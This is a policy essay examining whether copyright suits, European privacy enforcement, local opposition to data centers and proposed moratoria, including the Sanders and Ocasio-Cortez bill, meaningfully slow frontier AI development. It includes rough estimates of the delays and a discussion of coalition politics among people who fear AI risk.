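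None of these decisions stopped a developer from training. In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the music publishers' request to bar Anthropic from training on their lyrics until the case ended, mainly because money could compensate them if they won. She also worried about the order's scope, since it might have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers ‘remain very confident’ of winning Anthropic case*. TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use* quotes her concern that forcing the company to retrain released models "could impose unforeseeable costs". She treated these costs as a reason to refuse the order, though someone who wants to slow AI might welcome them.

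Anthropic agreed to maintain safeguards that keep Claude from reciting the publishers' lyrics. The safeguards change what users see but don't make the model less capable.

The owners of the Elvis Presley songs are asking the court to order that unauthorized copies be destroyed, including any in the model's weights, or parameters. Fox Rothschild says an order covering the weights would be a remarkable remedy. Such an order would also restrict far more of what makes AI dangerous than a fine does, but only temporarily, because the company could train a replacement without the songs.

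### How little of the danger copyright covers

Copyright restrictions depend on who owns a text, not on whether it is hazardous. Copyright also leaves facts free for anyone to use. Szpunar wrote that the law protects "only the specific form of expression" (quoted in Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google*). A developer that cannot license one chemistry textbook can train its model on another that covers the same chemistry.

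*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could perform without any disputed training material. The team collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and trained two models with seven billion parameters on it. The models performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations, which had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. Those Llama models were about two years old by then, and the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, which need far more text. Still, it suggests that even a strict rule would only slow developers and make their models somewhat worse, not stop development.

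AI training can also move abroad. In 2025, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training from its British suit against Stability AI because it could not show that the company had trained its model in Britain.

### What European privacy regulators did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. A company that uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds, and people can demand to see, correct or delete what it holds about them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Asking everyone on the internet for consent is impractical, so AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that their interest outweighs the harm to people's privacy.

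| Action | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023 | Four weeks | OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks and a way to object to training; in December 2024 the regulator fined it €15 million |
| Italy's order against DeepSeek, January 2025 | No end date | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
| Meta's pause on using European posts, June 2024 | Eleven months | Meta began training on them in May 2025 and let users object |

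Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT after a leak exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users but kept developing its models in the United States. When the regulator later fined OpenAI, the company called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question, and said it would appeal.

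Even the four-week block was easy to avoid. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time.

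DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A company without European offices or much European revenue has little to lose by ignoring such an order. DeepSeek had also already published its model for anyone to download, and an order about one company's data processing could not recall those copies.

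Meta's case came closest to restricting training itself. The company had planned to start training on Europeans' public posts on June 26, 2024, but paused at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises it for the whole EU, after the privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. In May 2025 a German court refused to block the revised plan. Meta released two major generations of models during the delay, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, so the pause limited what its models could learn about European languages and habits but did not stop the company from training them.

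Regulators did not order any company to delete its model in these cases, but in December 2024 the board of European data protection authorities said that they could if a model was trained on unlawfully processed data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. A regulator would need much more confidence to do this to a model with hundreds of millions of users. The EU is also moving toward looser rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed confirming in law that developers can rely on legitimate interests.

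### Measured effects of the GDPR

Economists have found that the GDPR had some large effects on ordinary technology companies. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. They argue that some of the missing apps would have been hits, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

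The estimate depends mostly on comparing Google's app store before and after the GDPR. The store serves the whole world, so no group of apps was clearly unaffected by the law, and other changes at Google may account for part of the fall.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture funding in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These figures cover only the law's first four months. They may also overstate the loss to technology as a whole, because investors who moved money from the EU to the United States would widen the gap without reducing total investment.

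*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, used records from a large cloud company. It found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than comparable American ones.

These studies give good reason to think that a broad data law can reduce the number of new firms, the money they raise and the amount of computing firms do. They can't show that it slows frontier AI, because the data predate ChatGPT and most of the firms were app makers, startups and ordinary businesses, for which legal fees are a significant expense. The leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, do most of their training outside Europe and can pay for compliance. A 15% cut in computing by European retailers and manufacturers has no obvious effect on the largest training runs.

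Some evidence suggests that the GDPR even helped the biggest technology companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these companies, and the market had become 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The number of outside companies that websites used had recovered by the end of 2018.

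### Lawsuits as a way to slow AI

Some people who fear advanced AI want to use these laws anyway. Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, which trains people in safety research, argued in 2024 that lawsuits could keep AI companies from scaling up further, and so are worth supporting whether or not one believes in copyright. Ellen saw evidence as the main obstacle, because authors can't sue over a book unless they know that a company copied it. The early case against Anthropic looked strong because the plaintiffs could identify their works. Ellen therefore favored laws that make developers disclose their training data.

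Bartz partly supports Ellen's view. The authors did find the evidence, and it cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, enough to buy 50,000 advanced chips at roughly $30,000 each. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents. The music publishers' latest complaint is 71 pages long and draws heavily on Anthropic's internal records, which neither legislators nor safety researchers could have demanded. But if a court can put a price on the harm, a rich company will pay it and keep scaling. Ellen's plan would work much better if courts began to order the deletion of models, or if damages approached the legal maximum.

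The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks stricter copyright would do harm. It considers training a fair use and argues that broad licensing requirements would entrench the largest companies and shut out small developers. EFF also regards the lawsuits as mostly attempts to gain leverage in settlement talks, and notes that a $2.5 billion market in licenses for training data already exists. It wrongly predicted that an appeals court was unlikely to side with Thomson Reuters against ROSS, but its argument that licensing would favor large companies doesn't depend on who wins in court.

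EFF's objection is based on concern for competition and free expression, so it carries different weight for someone worried about catastrophe. As with the chip controls, the effect on safety depends largely on where the danger comes from. Driving out small developers might help if the danger is that many groups have powerful models, but it would leave the few frontier companies with fewer rivals and perhaps more money to spend on the next model.

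ROSS's closure supports EFF's argument. Thomson Reuters sued the company in May 2020, and ROSS shut down in early 2021, saying that the suit had left it unable to raise money. Its product could only find passages in court opinions. The appeals court ruled more than five years after ROSS closed. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $13 billion in the month it agreed to settle the copyright suit against it.

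## Local opposition to data centers

AI developers need data centers, which are large buildings full of computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. One that Meta is building in Louisiana will use as much energy each day as New Orleans, according to *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025). A county board can refuse a data center outright, whereas the writers who sued Anthropic won money but could not stop it from training on books. By the autumn of 2026, residents worried mainly about bills, water and noise had stopped projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the governors of New York and Texas had ordered statewide pauses.

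### What residents object to

Higher electricity bills affect the most people. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that connecting a data center to the grid in one town can raise bills for everyone the same utility serves. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. The industry says it can cover its own costs. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) reports that a Louisiana utility expects its contract with Meta to save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. The effect on other customers' bills depends largely on how regulators divide the cost of new power lines and plants.

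Other complaints come from neighbors. In Newton County, Georgia, people living near a Meta data center describe poor water pressure and quality, and Ruddock reports that the site accounts for about 10% of the county's daily water use. Near the Louisiana site, car crashes have risen by 600% since construction traffic began, and an elementary school closed its playground as a precaution. Companies that don't want to wait for a grid connection often burn gas on site, which also pollutes the air.

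Residents also doubt that they will get much in return. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle has finished at least six of eight planned buildings on a huge AI campus. Its representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune reported that running the site would take about 100 people, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The company says the city will collect about $30 million a year in taxes. Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%, which may make tenants less favorable to the project than landlords.

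### Who can refuse a project

A data center developer usually needs zoning approval from a town or county, environmental permits from the state, and a connection to the power grid. Being refused any one of these can stop the project. Relae, which tracks cancellations, counted 16 projects that community opposition ended between July and September 2026. Local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Opponents can also target a project's fuel supply. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and the company issued a legal notice to protect itself from the cost of a delay (The Week, *Data centers*).

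Data centers are sometimes built despite local refusal. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and construction began weeks later. Developers had sued Saline Township over its zoning decision, and they also sued Chatham County, North Carolina. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* says developers are increasingly responding to opposition with such suits and have had some early wins. A small township may give in only because it cannot afford the lawyers.

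States can take away local governments' power to block data centers, much as federal pre-emption can displace a state's AI law. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduced local zoning powers over data centers, while New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. In Hood County, Texas, officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it, according to Fortune (2026).

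### How many people object, and why

Opposition has grown quickly. In August 2026, 75% of Americans polled by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research said they would oppose a data center near their home, while a year earlier the public was roughly split (Random Lengths News (2026)). Unusually, conservative Republicans are closer to Democrats on this issue than moderate Republicans are. Spotlight PA (2026) reports survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed local data centers, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.

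Dangers from AI itself seem to be a minor part of the complaints. Tom's Hardware lists land, noise, electricity and water as the protesters' concerns, and TechRadar adds air pollution and doubtful economic promises. Neither list includes loss of control of AI, though both are journalists' summaries rather than poll results. This fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about human extinction persuaded people least.

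People may worry about AI more than their stated reasons suggest, though. A poll about a nearby data center tends to draw answers about the building itself. A zoning board can refuse a permit over noise or water but generally not over what the servers compute, so an opponent who fears AI has good reason to talk about noise. When Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's pause, she said that for many Americans "the specter of unchecked AI brings up fear, anxiety, a lot of worry" (Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026)). A general dislike of AI probably makes people less willing to put up with the noise. It is hard to tell how many opponents would drop their objections if the building housed something else.

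### From county moratoria to state pauses

Local governments were the first to restrict data centers. By June 2026, about 100 towns and counties had adopted moratoria, with clusters in the Midwest and Southeast (Garofalo and Adelson, *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*). Officials typically use the time to rewrite zoning rules. Coweta County, Georgia, stopped approvals for 180 days, and in Groton, Connecticut, a temporary halt led to a ban (AI Now Institute). Ohio, Oregon and Arizona paused tax breaks instead, so developers can still build without them.

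States then began to consider wider pauses. The table lists the main ones, with figures in megawatts. One megawatt supplies about 250 Texas homes at peak demand, according to Texas Standard. The details come from Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) and two National Law Review articles, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* and *Texas Large Loads*.

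| Measure | What it pauses | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | New data centers above 20 megawatts | 18 months | Vetoed in April |
| New York executive order | State environmental permits for data centers of about 50 megawatts or more | Up to a year from July 14 | In force |
| New York bill | State environmental permits from 20 megawatts up | One year | On its way to the governor |
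| Texas grid pause | Approvals to switch on data centers of 75 megawatts or more | Since August 3, with no fixed end | No public sign that it has ended |
| Texas permit pause | State environmental permits for data centers | September 21 to November 16 | Over |

Maine would have been the first state with such a law. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because legislators refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The legislature could not override her veto, but the state ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council.

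Hochul's order makes New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. Its stated purpose is to give officials time to study how large data centers affect the grid, water, air and climate goals. The pause can therefore end without any change in the safety of AI models, even though Hochul spoke about fear of AI at the signing.

The New York bill goes further than the order. It would make large data centers pay for all the grid upgrades and price increases they cause, and meet renewable energy targets. It exempts projects already under construction. Its environmental study would take up to 18 months, so the one-year moratorium could expire before the results arrive. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill's supporters were still rallying on December 2 for the governor to sign it.

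### What Texas did

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had earlier welcomed the industry, imposed two administrative pauses, though the state never passed a moratorium. News reports often confuse the two pauses. In August he ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the Texas grid, and ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving large ones the same day. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits until the audit was complete. The agency started issuing them again on November 16, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. Its first permit after resuming appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

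The Texas pauses were less restrictive than they sounded. Many data centers do not need ERCOT's approval, according to Texas Standard. Kern cites a report by two campaign groups that, within days of the September order, the environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centers. Abbott's spokesman replied that no permits had been approved. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that in August industry leaders praised the audit and outside observers doubted that it would curb growth.

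Abbott paused the permits six weeks before an election, which suggests that he was thinking of the voters. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the pause as the latest of several escalating efforts to slow construction before the vote. If Abbott hoped to win over opponents of data centers, it did not work, because he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium. She takes office in January and intends to keep her moratorium in place until legislators write stricter rules (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). But she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).

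### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that combined the local complaints with fear of AI. The House text, Ocasio-Cortez's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the country. It opens with warnings from AI executives and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

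The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling, which AI chips often need and ordinary web servers mostly don't. The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and that met these conditions:

- The federal government approves AI products before release, to ensure that they do not threaten health, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
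- Workers share the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

Unlike a state pause, the bill is meant to limit how many data centers are built abroad instead. It would forbid the export of chips and servers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. At present that would probably block exports to most of America's allies as well as China.

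Once the moratorium ended, the safety condition would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which is a common gap in rules about release. During the moratorium, however, the bill would restrict all new data center capacity, including capacity for secret models. The moratorium would therefore cover more of the danger than the laws meant to replace it.

Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), a hostile account, quotes two Democratic senators who oppose the bill. John Fetterman called the idea "China First" and Mark Warner called it "idiocy". According to Lacalle's *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026), Sanders repeated his demand after the midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause to be a priority on the new House majority's first day. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who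 says that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor".

### Counting canceled projects

The two most cited counts of stopped projects measure different things. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and its later figures combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they delayed. The table also includes Relae's count.

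| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | January–September | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September only | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
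| Relae | July–September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

For the first half of the year, Heatmap's figures imply about $130 billion of cancellations, while Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of projects blocked or delayed. Heatmap's total should be smaller because it covers only cancellations, but most of Data Center Watch's total may be delays, in which case the gap should be wider. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* splits Data Center Watch's first count, which ran to March 2025, into $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of projects delayed by at least six months. If the same split held in 2026, only about $56 billion of the $198 billion was blocked, less than half of the cancellations implied by Heatmap's figures.

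Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers find projects and estimate their value. Heatmap searched public records and financial information, and only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment, so each group has to decide how to treat the rest. For July to September, Heatmap's figure is twice Relae's even though both counted cancellations. A developer may also drop a project because of a combination of local opposition, a missing power line and a lender's doubts, and the researchers have to decide whether to attribute that cancellation to the opposition.

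Delayed projects may still open, and courts may let blocked ones proceed. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met opposition this year were canceled. Its total leaves out some projects that the New York and Texas pauses are delaying.

Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. The $260 billion is about 9% of that. Comparing it with a single year's spending, as commentators often do, exaggerates the effect, because a canceled project would have spread its costs over several years. Much of the money would also have gone to chips, which the company can install elsewhere.

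Nobody has published a reliable count of how many canceled projects moved elsewhere. AI Now describes one that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Trade groups warn that New York's pause will send investment to Virginia, Texas and Georgia (Forkast), though they have an interest in making the pause look futile. Some cancellations may not mean the loss of a data center, because developers apply in several places for a single one. Texas now makes them disclose duplicate requests within the state.

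### Projects that might have stalled anyway

Local opposition slows construction only when it delays or blocks data centers that would otherwise have been built, and many proposed ones would not have been. In June, the head of Texas's utility commission said that much of the demand in the queue at ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, "will not actually come here". By August the queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier.

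Projects with real backing face shortages too. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late because of limited power, scarce grid equipment and local opposition. The Week also lists shortages of gas turbines and workers, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

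These shortages make local bans less effective. If the industry is short of turbines and a county rejects a data center, that project's turbines go to the next site in line, and the country ends up with about as many working data centers as before. A ban has more effect when the main shortage is of approved land and grid connections.

Funding may become a tighter limit on data center construction than local opposition. Technology stocks fell sharply in November, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. But MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that AI stocks were already falling before the vote because investors doubted that revenue would cover the spending. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030, against $3.6 trillion of related revenue. If construction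 slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to moratoria and how much to cautious lenders.

### How long a state ban delays AI

A rough estimate of the delay multiplies four numbers:

delay = length of the ban × share of planned capacity it blocks × share not displaced × dependence on new sites

The last number is included because AI progress also comes from inventing better methods and putting faster chips into old data centers, not just from building new ones.

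Texas has about 6.5 gigawatts of data centers under construction, roughly a fifth of the national total, according to LeoDex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding*. The example uses that fifth as the state's share of planned capacity. It estimates New York's share at 2%. Projects seeking about 12 gigawatts are waiting to connect there, and some of them are not data centers. New York has about 0.5% of planned American capacity if its queue is as speculative as Texas's whole queue, and about 3.6% if all 12 gigawatts are as likely to be built as the projects in ERCOT's top tier. The example assumes 15% for Virginia, where Loudoun County has the world's largest concentration of big data centers.

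The other inputs are also assumptions. Other states could easily absorb most of New York's projects, so the assumed loss is only 20% of the blocked work. They would have more trouble absorbing projects from Texas or Virginia, so the assumed loss there is half. Dependence on new sites is set at 30% in every case.

| One-year ban in | Share of planned capacity | Not displaced | Dependence on new sites | Delay |
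|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2% | 20% | 30% | About 11 hours |
| Virginia | 15% | 50% | 30% | About 8 days |
| Texas | 20% | 50% | 30% | About 11 days |

According to an estimate attributed to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, a one-year state ban would cause a delay of 5 to 10 hours. His figure is easy to reproduce for a state like New York, though he may have reasoned differently. Ten hours is 0.11% of a year. If the ban blocks 2% of capacity, the delay is 5 to 10 hours when the last two factors multiply to between 3% and 6%, and in the table they multiply to 6%. For Texas they would have to multiply to less than 0.6%, which would mean that nearly every blocked project moved or that new sites hardly mattered. The estimate is reasonable for a state with little planned capacity but probably much too low for Texas or Virginia.

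The estimated delay depends heavily on the guesses. New York's ban delays progress by under three hours if it affects 0.5% of capacity. The delay is nearly a week if the ban affects 3.6% of capacity, half of the work is lost, and progress depends entirely on new sites. The delay would not start right away either, because a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build. A project that New York refuses in 2026 would not have trained anything until late 2027 or 2028.

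By the same method, if 20% of the work is lost, the cancellations that Heatmap counted delay AI by about two days for each year that the sites stay empty. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would impose a national ban, which would leave companies no other state to move to. It would also restrict chip exports and stop companies from upgrading existing sites. If 80% of the work were lost and dependence on new sites rose to 60%, each year of the ban would delay AI by almost six months. This delay is longer mainly because a national ban blocks all planned capacity instead of about 9% of it. The assumed share of work lost is also four times as large, and the assumed dependence on new sites is twice as large.

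### Training and everyday use

The calculation treats all computing alike, but training a new model is easier to move away from a state that opposes data centers than answering customers' questions is. A company can train a model anywhere with enough power, because nobody is waiting for a reply. It has some reason to use data centers near its customers to answer their questions, though for a chatbot the extra distance adds only a fraction of a second.

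The size limits in these rules also allow a lot of AI training. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 50-megawatt data center can run some 36,000 of Nvidia's H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would need about 12 weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Utah's proposed law. Newer chips would need less time. New York chose its threshold to protect the grid, and a site small enough to be exempt from the order could still train a model using that many operations.

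If data centers did become scarce, AI companies would decide which work to cut, and a company that feared falling behind would be tempted to limit customers' use before limiting training. MacCarthy and Klaus instead expect slower construction to push developers toward useful applications. They may be right about companies that need revenue soon, but Anthropic can afford to put training first for some time with the money from its sale of shares.

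## Whether people who fear a technology should back restrictions adopted for other reasons

People who fear a technology disagree about whether to support restrictions that others want for different reasons. The dispute is sharpest over AI, because residents angry about bills and noise have stopped far more data centers than campaigns about human extinction have.

Supporting a restriction can mean three things. A person can welcome it, which only requires being glad of the delay and not opposing the rule. A person can campaign for it, which takes time, money and reputation that could go to something else. Or a person can adopt its stated reasons, for example by telling neighbors that a data center will drain their wells. A person can do one of these without the others. Opponents of abortion had won the ban on trials of edited embryos, but when Marcy Darnovsky defended it in 2019, her reasons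 did not depend on abortion.

### The left-right coalitions

One argument for joining other people's campaigns is that broad alliances win. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the ban's opponents as a mixture of left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and nationalists such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a child protection law her legislature had just passed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to the loss of states' rights. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build a superior mind.

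The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, has since tried to give such an alliance a program. Bannon signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) along with Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, says the coalition wrote its 33 principles at a series of workshops. One would prohibit developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. In a poll published with the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe.

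None of the principles mentions data centers, so people who fear extinction can build a broad alliance around that danger without relying on local grievances. But signing a principle is easier than agreeing on how to carry it out. In September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at an event the institute held in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. They also disagreed about who should act. According to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, Sanders wanted legislation and Bannon wanted Trump to use executive power.

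Some of these people have come together over data centers, while others have split. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that Bannon supports restricting them. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supports the spirit of the declaration. But Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that some unions have formed a group with AI companies. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, says the group's first job is to stop states from blocking data centers.

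Most opponents of data centers don't seem to fear that AI will cause extinction. Andy Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI but spends much of his time correcting false claims about data centers, cites a Heatmap poll that let opponents give their reasons in their own words. Very few mentioned anything like a worry about losing control of AI. Masley adds that people with environmental complaints often also believe AI is useless, which gives them little reason to think it could become dangerous.

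### Alliances that depend on a vague word

The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a group whose members share a word but mean different things by it. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* describes conversations over about ten years in which he asked people what they meant by consciousness. The roughly thirty conversations he remembered produced 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and sensing the position of one's limbs. Nearly everyone considered consciousness valuable. More than 80% seemed surprised when he told them what others had answered.

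The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence of how common such confusion is. The mechanism is still plausible, because the more meanings people can read into a vague word, the larger the alliance defending it becomes. A precise definition would split the alliance, so its members tend to avoid one, often without intending to. Alliances that leave their terms vague also last longer.

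Critch suggested that "safety" might be another word of this kind. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics, Gage writes that some groups use it to mean preventing extinction and others use it to mean preventing bias and discrimination. "Pause" is at least as vague. In Coweta County, Georgia, it meant 180 days without data center approvals. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez use it to mean a national halt to data center construction. Some people who fear extinction use it to mean an international halt to training more powerful models, with inspections.

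These differences hardly matter while an alliance is trying to stop something. Everyone who opposed the ban on state AI laws wanted senators to vote the same way, and nobody had to say which state laws were worth keeping. But a new law must specify what it covers, when it ends and who enforces it. If it makes data centers pay for their own power lines, residents worried about their bills may be satisfied and stop campaigning, even though the law does nothing for people worried about the AI models run there.

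In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht predicts that safety advocates would lose the argument over such details. Campaigns about jobs, wealth and the environment have more supporters and stronger lobbies, so drafters will probably give up export controls or limits on what companies do internally if they have to compromise. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries and would put off slow treaty negotiations. Leicht thinks a halt in the United States alone would be worse than none, because AI development would start again in countries where American voters have no influence.

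*contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this prediction is oddly specific, because it requires safety advocates to be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to affect its terms. It also argues that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht answered that a small group can easily have enough influence to damage its own position but too little to redirect a large movement.

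The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill gives some support to the reply, since it includes both a safety condition and an export ban. But its sponsors have not yet had to give up anything for votes. Talks between critics of data centers and the industry were a better test. In *‘Backroom conversations’ derail data center group*, Willson describes these talks, which the Rockefeller Foundation sponsored between companies such as Google and Anthropic and environmental groups such as the Sierra Club. They were supposed to produce a national agreement on clean power, jobs and benefits to local economies.

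After the midterm elections, more than 100 environmental and progressive groups objected to the talks, partly because few community groups were taking part. The Natural Resources Defense Council threatened to leave, and the organizers called off a meeting. The critics were divided over whether to negotiate rules or fight construction altogether. They have far more in common with each other than with people who fear extinction, so Leicht has good reason to expect trouble when a wider alliance tries to write a law.

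### Whether the delay would be useful

The simplest reason to welcome a restriction is that any delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to prepare. A long enough delay could also leave some important decisions to the president who takes office in 2029.

An older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that safety researchers need capable models to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to work with, so they mostly did theoretical work. This would have been a reasonable objection to a pause that began in 2019, but it is a much weaker objection to limits on construction now. Researchers could keep studying every existing model, and those models are far more capable than GPT-3.

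It is less clear that companies would use the time well. Anthropic moved staff to safety work around the time of its six-week training delay. A company that lacks computing power because a county refused it a permit hasn't chosen to shift its efforts toward safety, and it might cut safety experiments before anything that earns money.

Companies might also catch up after a restriction ends. While it is in force, they can save money, and researchers can design better chips and more efficient training methods. AI might then improve in one large jump instead of gradually. That could be more dangerous, because gradual progress lets researchers find problems in a weaker model before anyone builds a much stronger one.

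Suppose that each year a company doubles its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, so its effective computing power grows sixfold. A two-year ban on construction would freeze its computing power, but its methods would keep improving.

| | No ban | Ban, then yearly doubling resumes | Ban, then the company builds everything it missed in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over the first two years | 36-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold |
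| Growth in the third year | 6-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold |
| Total after three years | 216-fold | 54-fold | 216-fold |
| Remaining delay | None | About nine months | None |

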